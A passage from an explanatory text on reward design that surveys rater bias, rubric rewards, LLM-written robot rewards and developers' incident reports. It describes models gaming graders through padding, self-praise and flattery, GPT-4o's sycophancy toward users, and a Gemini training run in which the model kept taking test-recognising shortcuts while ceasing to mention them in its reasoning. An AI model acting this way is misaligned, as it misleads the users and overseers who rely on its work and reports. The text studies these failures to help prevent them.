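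To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to a text. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives high probability to conventional wording. They write the reward that raters' choices produce as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y),

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the real quality of answer y, p_ref(y) is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias. As before, the best policy under the usual penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The biased reward adds a factor of exp(α log p_ref(y)/β), which equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so the result is proportional to

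p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and training makes common answers more common even when they are no better than the others. For example, a base model might suggest three equally good cat names 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without the bias, training keeps those proportions. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the proportions become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

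The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

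That is a substantial bias, but part of it may be good judgment. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may also be more probable under a base model. The analysis controls only for correctness, so it counts a preference for clarity as bias.

The measurement also differs from the derivation because it uses the average log-probability per token instead of the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token name, but for answers of 50 tokens each, the exponent with β = 0.1 is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 50), or about 1.11, instead of 6.7. The measured bias could therefore make short answers much more repetitive but explain only a little of the sameness of long stories.

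Zhang and colleagues also tested a workaround that needs no training. They asked for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. The diversity score in the table is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers, averaged over about ten models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| A list of answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
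| A list with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Human raters also found the answers given with probabilities more varied. Much of the gain came from asking for a list, especially for jokes, and the probabilities added a few points. So the trained models could still produce variety that they didn't show when asked for one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found an extreme case in which more than 94% of calls gave the same option when the correct behaviour was to choose evenly among several.

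Neither result shows how much of the lost variety is due to raters. To find out, someone would have to train two models the same way, one on the original choices and one on choices corrected for typicality. Other stages of training also affect variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers, with no reward, can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its examples, depending on the model and the data.

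### Giving credit for what looks done

Raters can also mistake a sign of quality for quality itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Flattery can earn good ratings in the same way, as OpenAI found in 2025 after an update to its model GPT-4o.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures a similar error in robotics. Two authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The researchers then compared these ratings with the clips' benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

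| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: moving objects with a robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Assistax: helping a person, such as by scratching an itch | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

On Assistax, the robot's arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. The raters gave credit for the pose. If a designer used such ratings as a reward, a robot could earn a high reward by holding a plausible pose without touching the right spot.

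The size of the gap is uncertain because the Assistax score is the share of time steps on which the tool is on target with suitable force, whereas the raters judged the whole clip. A robot that scratched the itch properly for a quarter of the clip might deserve a rating above 0.25. The weak correlation is better evidence because it doesn't require the two scales to match, but its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.76.

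### Turning a list of criteria into a score

Instead of asking which answer is better, a designer can list what a good answer should contain. Such a list is a *rubric*, and a language model checks the answer against it. In the usual formula, each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one by importance. One version of their reward gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and mistakes to avoid 0.9. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and the rubric has five criteria:

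| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how the drugs interact | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids false statements about doses | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The long answer gives a false dose and still gets the higher reward, because two extra pieces of content outweigh the mistake. The designer could fix this case by raising the last weight. But if the false statement were about storing the tablets, the long answer would get a perfect 1.0, because none of the criteria covers storage. No choice of weights would help, just as none could make the Lunar Lander reward account for a feature it didn't measure.

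### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Compared with a reward in which the grader marked each answer from 1 to 10, the best rubric reward produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

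A smaller experiment separates some of the causes. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Some graders or rubric writers also saw a *reference answer*, which is a good answer to the same question.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
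| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added about 8 points, as did a rubric alone, and the two together added 12. Rubrics helped, but much of the improvement came from telling the grader or the rubric writer what a good answer looks like, and someone has to know that already.

For the rubric rewards in this table, the grader reads all the criteria and gives one overall mark instead of using the weighted formula. This worked best in the main experiments too, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights "brittle". It also leaves the grader to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other.

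HealthBench is a favourable test for this method. Doctors wrote its criteria, but it also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. A model that had learned to get high grades from GPT-4o-mini would do well on both. The multiple-choice results avoid most of this problem, and the gain there was smaller.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, tested this worry directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%.

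Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the model's apparent late progress was false. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

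Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 33%, the largest group, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting each two-part criterion might therefore help with either grader, though the researchers didn't test this.

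Other researchers have seen models exploit graders more openly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the known methods. A language model grader may give credit to an essay that ends with self-praise, which a human teacher would probably notice.

### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

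A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average changes were:

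| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The ibuprofen example shows how this can happen. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to what an answer should contain. Only 8.6% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became much longer and made more false claims.

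Language models wrote the rubrics in that training set, but people write similar ones. In HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors, 76% of the weight goes to content that should be present. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs in a few minutes, but nobody can list all the false or irrelevant things an answer might add.

One weakness of the study is that models rather than people made the comparisons, and judges without a rubric have their own preferences. The study also ran each set-up only once and didn't test whether adding more negative criteria would solve the problem. Still, the same judges reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed, so their general grading ability can't explain the difference.

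Rubrics may work better when combined with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used rubric rewards for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with known answers. The combination did better than either alone. The checks reward factual accuracy, while most of the weight in rubrics goes to other criteria.

### Having a model write the reward code

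For robots, a designer can have a language model write the reward function itself. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Eureka, in 2023. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It then gives the language model a record of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch. This automates the trial and error that designers usually do by hand.

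Many variations followed, each with its own additions and tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 methods into a common framework called BIRD and ran six of them under the same conditions on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. In most of the searches, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 policies. REvolve, a method that maintains several groups of promising rewards, did best overall. The other five had surprisingly similar results.

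The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored best under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation.

Plausible ideas, such as adding tips on reward engineering or writing fewer candidates in later rounds, showed no clear benefit. They could still help a little, since nine tasks may be too few to detect a small effect. With 30 comparisons, one of the four successes could also be luck. But several of the failed ideas were the researchers' own, which suggests experts' intuitions about how to revise a reward are unreliable even when a machine does the revising.

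Later rounds also brought smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights rather than what the reward measures. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had only four numbers to adjust. A language model could add a new term, but apparently it seldom makes such large changes.

As further evidence, they measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. This distance is 0 for rewards that favour the same policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, it started at 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds, which shows that the search wasn't rediscovering the benchmark's reward. But it is weak evidence about the weights, because a reward could change completely and stay at the same distance from the benchmark's.

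Revision helped on some tasks. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, a language model with a budget of 16 rewards did about as well writing them all at once as writing them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results. Feedback seems useful mainly when the first attempts fail.

The researchers combined simple choices to build two methods that ranked first and second overall. One of them used a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to judge how well each trained policy had done from frames of its behavior, without using the benchmark's scores.

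### Better scores from stranger behaviour

None of the methods, including the two new ones, consistently produced both successful and natural behaviour on the harder tasks. The nine policies that earned over 75% of the HumanoidBench reward while moving unnaturally came from these automated searches. In an Assistax task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The force was measured in the simulator, whereas the naturalness ratings were the two authors' judgments.

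The search still depended on human reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hid the benchmark's reward from the language model, but on HumanoidBench and Assistax most of the methods used that reward to choose among the rewards the model wrote. Any loophole in the benchmark's reward therefore affected which ones they selected. A stronger search would probably find such loopholes more often.

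Replacing the score with a model that watches video avoids that fault, but the video may not show what matters, since a 3-kilonewton push can look like a gentle one. The researchers found that, on poor policies, their video judge was about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters were. On the best-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of this "error" could be good judgment, because HumanoidBench often gave high scores to absurd behaviour. On tasks with sound scores, though, errors like these would make the judge least useful when the search has to choose between good policies.

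People also had to fix the evidence given to the video judge. Some task descriptions were inaccurate, and some clips didn't show the important part of the task. The judge had scored those clips anyway, and people discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips themselves.

### What the designer still decides

Handing the judgment to raters or a language model removes some mistakes. Nobody has to guess how many points a warning about bleeding is worth compared with a clear sentence, and people can reward qualities that they couldn't put into a formula. But the designer still chooses the raters, the answers they compare, the strength of the penalty, the grader and the score used to pick the winner. Several of these look like technical settings, but they can determine whether some people's preferences, such as those of the tea drinkers, are ever met.

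When a designer hands the judgment to raters or a language model, the judge's habits shape the reward in place of the designer's. Raters favour familiar text, and doctors and language models both write rubrics that mostly list things to include. These habits are harder to notice than P25's mistake because they are spread over thousands of choices or hidden in a reward model. Unlike a plain formula, the judge can also misread an answer, and training then favours answers that the judge overrates because it misread them.

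The pencil-and-paper checks still work in a modified form. A designer can't calculate a reward model's scores by hand, but she can give it a short correct answer and a long one with a false claim, and see which scores higher. She can do the same with a familiar joke and an equally good unfamiliar one, or with a robot that touches the patient and one that only appears to. If the false answer, the familiar joke or the apparent touch scores higher, she has found a fault before a policy learns to exploit it.

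## Tracing a released model's behaviour back to its reward

Some faults in a reward get past every check and appear only when people use the trained model. The developer then has to trace something odd in the model's answers back to the part of the reward that encouraged it. This is difficult because a commercial model trains on many rewards at once, and the developer changes several things between versions. Outsiders can rarely do it, since they see neither the rewards nor the answers the model wrote during training.

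The best evidence therefore comes from developers' own accounts. OpenAI wrote two of the most useful, both about ChatGPT. Google wrote another, about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

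OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The designers reasonably assumed that the buttons would help them tell good answers from bad ones, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people may press thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it is pleasant. OpenAI believes that user feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

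The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes like these can still combine to cause a fault. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the comparison 2 points towards flattery. The frank answer stays ahead by 1 point with either change alone but falls behind by 1 with both, so testing each change separately would not reveal the fault.

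OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good test results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

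The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model earns more reward in training and also does better in the test. The testers' impressions, though vague, did not depend on this feedback.

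A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that quitting their job tomorrow is a brave idea may press thumbs-up at once and regret quitting a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret. OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also added tests for flattery to its launch process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

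OpenAI doesn't say how much more often the updated model flattered people or how much weight the thumbs signal had, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment". Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so the improvement that followed is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but not of which part did. To test the thumbs signal's role, OpenAI would have had to train the model again without it, and it reports no such experiment. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because the shorter statement describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the longer one describes it as an addition in this update. Both can be true if the company had previously used the feedback in some other way.

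### The goblins

OpenAI had better evidence in a case that began later the same year, because a computer can count particular words much more easily than it can count flattery. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way, and staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

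This did not seem especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

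Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response. (This is a ratio of mentions, so one response with five goblins counts as much as five responses with one each.)

A ratio of 78 to 1 shows where to look, but it does not show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy personality came with a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might produce a few mentions of goblins without special training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games.

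OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. Since the task was the same, users' interests could not explain a difference in scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

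That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the figure is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward had no overall tendency to favour creatures and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. An investigator who searched through dozens of reward signals might find one that did this well by luck. But the clustering had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so luck is not a very good explanation.

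Even a slight preference in the reward could have been enough if the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does. If two of eight playful answers mention goblins and score 0.72 while the other six score 0.70, training favours the goblin answers as strongly as if the scores were 1 and 0.

The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or a more playful style that may have come with it. Someone could test this by changing "goblin" to "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI does not report trying this. The distinction makes little difference to users, since training would have made goblins more common either way, but it matters for the repair. Correcting for the word would address a reward that favours the word, but if the reward favours a certain style of joke, training might just make another animal common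 instead.

### How the goblins got out

The designers applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and presumably expected it to affect only those answers. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per 1,000 answers with the prompt, they might rise from 1 to 3 without it. The rate in ordinary conversations was still far lower, but these are so much more common that they accounted for a third of all goblin mentions.

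Later training then made the habit stronger. Developers often reuse a model's own answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate examples. Playful answers had earned high rewards, and some of them contained goblins. When such answers became examples, the next round of training taught the model to write more like them, and it produced still more goblins. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

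OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a news report, quotes the instruction, which also mentions pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

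These repairs provide limited evidence about the reward. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the personality, but this only removed the setting in which the model mentioned them most, without retraining the model. The rise in GPT-5.5 is more informative because it shows that the habit no longer needed the personality. But the habit could have come from the reward, the examples in the fine-tuning data, or both. A later model trained without either would show whether the repair had worked, but not how much each had contributed. To measure their separate effects, OpenAI would need to train two more models, removing only the reward from one model's training and only the examples from the other's.

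### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A model's reasoning trace often helps developers find out why it did something, so a reward that changes what the model writes there can hide other faults. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer writing about shortcuts while still taking them.

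Google measured the effects in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passage:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

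The solutions showed that the problem was growing, but a search of the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have suggested that it was shrinking.

The 61% fall most likely counts terms, so a trace that used to discuss a shortcut five times and now discusses it twice would add to the fall even though it still mentions the shortcut. By a rough calculation, the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to fell much less. Out of 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would mention about 89 and leave 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. The number mentioned would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the number unmentioned quadrupled. The calculation is rough because the 26% counts features that suggest a shortcut, not shortcuts themselves.

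A small example shows why a model would earn more reward by not mentioning a shortcut in its trace. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, with a penalty of 1 point whenever the grader notices a shortcut. The grader notices 30% of shortcuts from the solution alone, and 90% if it can also read a trace in which the model admits to the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the solution |
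|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the grader reads the reasoning, mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward by 0.6 points, so the best policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the incentive to conceal the shortcut, which preserves the evidence in the reasoning. But the shortcut still earns more than an honest attempt, and fixing that requires a grader that catches more shortcuts in the solutions.

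Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is stronger evidence of cause than OpenAI has for either flattery or goblins, because it compares training with and without the suspected signal. However, it is still one small run, and it may have differed from the first in other ways. The quoted result also covers only how much the model talked about shortcuts, so it doesn't directly show that silent shortcuts would have stayed rare. According to Dragan and Popa, the case illustrates why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

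OpenAI made a similar mistake with models that it did release, and found no comparable harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found that the company had accidentally graded the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought" (CoT), in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI's analyses found no clear loss in how well the traces reveal misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The results may differ because Google's penalty specifically targeted shortcuts, while a grader that merely has access to the reasoning may seldom change its score because of it.

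The mistake seems easy to make. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had also accidentally graded the reasoning of its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that successors trained on examples of such a model's reasoning could partly inherit the concealment, much as GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited its goblins.

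### A procedure for tracing a habit

OpenAI's investigation of the goblins comes closest to a method that other developers could copy. Together with Google's comparison of two runs, it suggests five steps:

1. *Measure where the behaviour clusters.* Count it per response, separately for each model version, personality and kind of request. An even spread suggests a cause that affects everything, such as a reward applied to all conversations.
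2. *Compare outputs to the same prompt with and without the behaviour.* This removes differences in what people asked. It works better still if an editor changes only the behaviour and leaves the rest of the answer alone.
3. *Score both outputs under each reward component.* The total can hide the culprit, because one component may favour the behaviour while another opposes it.
4. *Follow the rate through training.* If the behaviour was already rising before the suspected reward came into use, something else started it.
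5. *Remove the signal and check later models.* Ideally, train two copies from the same starting point, one with the signal and one without. Examples of the behaviour have to come out of the training data too.

The scores from step 3 also help show whether a reward is strong enough to explain the change in behaviour. If training uses the usual penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the old model, a reward that favours a behaviour by d points multiplies its odds by e^(d/β) once training has converged. If d equals β, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, which is close to the 175% rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1. For a behaviour to become 50 times as common, d would have to be nearly four times β. A much smaller measured preference would suggest a second cause, such as the fine-tuning data.

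Researchers have begun to trace a model's behaviour back to its reward more precisely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training set-ups.

OpenAI could have used the same steps on GPT-4o before the launch. Its staff already suspected that flattery was a risk, so they could have written a frank and a flattering reply to each of a few hundred prompts and scored both under the old and new reward mixtures. If the flattering replies had overtaken the frank ones under the new mixture, OpenAI would have had a measurement to support the testers' feeling that something was off. The test would have needed no training run and no users.

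The procedure works only if someone has noticed the behaviour and found a way to detect it. A word search can find mentions of goblins. Detecting flattery requires a judge who can tell it from deserved praise, and that judge may also be swayed by flattery. Silent shortcuts are the hardest to detect, because the developer has to recognise them in the solutions, and a developer who could do that reliably could already have built a better penalty.

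### Which cases become public

Companies choose which investigations to publish, and they had little reason to withhold these. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the GPT-4o update went wrong, and many of them had noticed. The goblins were mostly harmless and rather funny. Google's penalty affected a small run that contributed to no product. Companies have less reason to disclose a fault that is embarrassing, still unrepaired and not publicly known, although the reports of accidentally graded reasoning show that they sometimes publish mistakes they could have kept quiet.

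Successful investigations are also more likely to be published. A team that never finds the cause of a strange habit, or traces it to an ordinary software bug, may have little to write up. The published cases are good evidence that a small part of a reward can change how a model behaves, sometimes far from where the designers applied it, but they don't show what share of strange behaviour comes from rewards. To measure that, a company would have to publish every oddity it investigated over some period, including those unrelated to the reward.

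## Telling a faulty reward from other limits on learning

A system can go wrong even when its reward is right. To find out whether the reward is at fault, a designer can use the training reward to score both the behaviour she wanted and the behaviour she got. If the learned behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the learner failed to find it.

Suppose a robot is meant to carry a parcel to the flat named on its label. It earns 10 points when a tracker registers the delivery and loses 0.1 points for each second the run lasts, up to 60 seconds. Reading the label and walking to the right flat takes 40 seconds, so the intended behaviour earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. The designer forgot that the tracker also registers a delivery when the parcel is left on a shelf in the lobby.

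| What the robot learned | Seconds | Its return | Return of the wanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the parcel on the lobby shelf | 5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Wait at the entrance | 60 | −6 | 6 |
| Walk to the flat with the red door | 40 | 6 | 6 |

In the lobby shelf case, the reward is at fault. The waiting robot's reward ranks the two behaviours correctly, but the robot presumably never reached the right flat by chance.

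The robot in the last row trained only in buildings where the right flat had a red door. In a building where the red door belongs to a neighbour, it would earn −4, while a robot that read the label would still earn 6. The reward is fine here too, but training never included such a building, so the designer should add some. The reward would be at fault if the robot had learned to throw parcels at the right door, because the tracker doesn't register broken contents and the robot would tie with a careful one in every building. So when two behaviours tie in training, the designer has to score both again in situations that training left out.

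Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the red-door problem in 2022 by training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

The comparison shows whether a reward ranks two behaviours correctly, but not whether the reward helps a learner get from one to the other. A bonus for approaching the stairs might help the waiting robot, just as a small penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' agent. So a new reward might still help even when the comparison shows that the learner failed. The comparison also requires an example of the wanted behaviour to score, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

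### What the starting model can already do

If a language model never produces a correct solution, a reward for correct solutions has nothing to reinforce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training with 1-or-0 rewards lets a model solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve sometimes.

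They used a measure called *pass@k*. The model gets k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Before training, a model might solve each of the two problems on a test in 2% of attempts. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

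| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, yet the untrained model can solve more of the test.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness only. On six sets of problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on a hard competition but eventually fell behind. Tests of programming and of questions about images gave similar results.

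A model with 128 attempts could sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read every correct answer to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one soundly reasoned answer. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one soundly reasoned answer. On the hard competition, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 such problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

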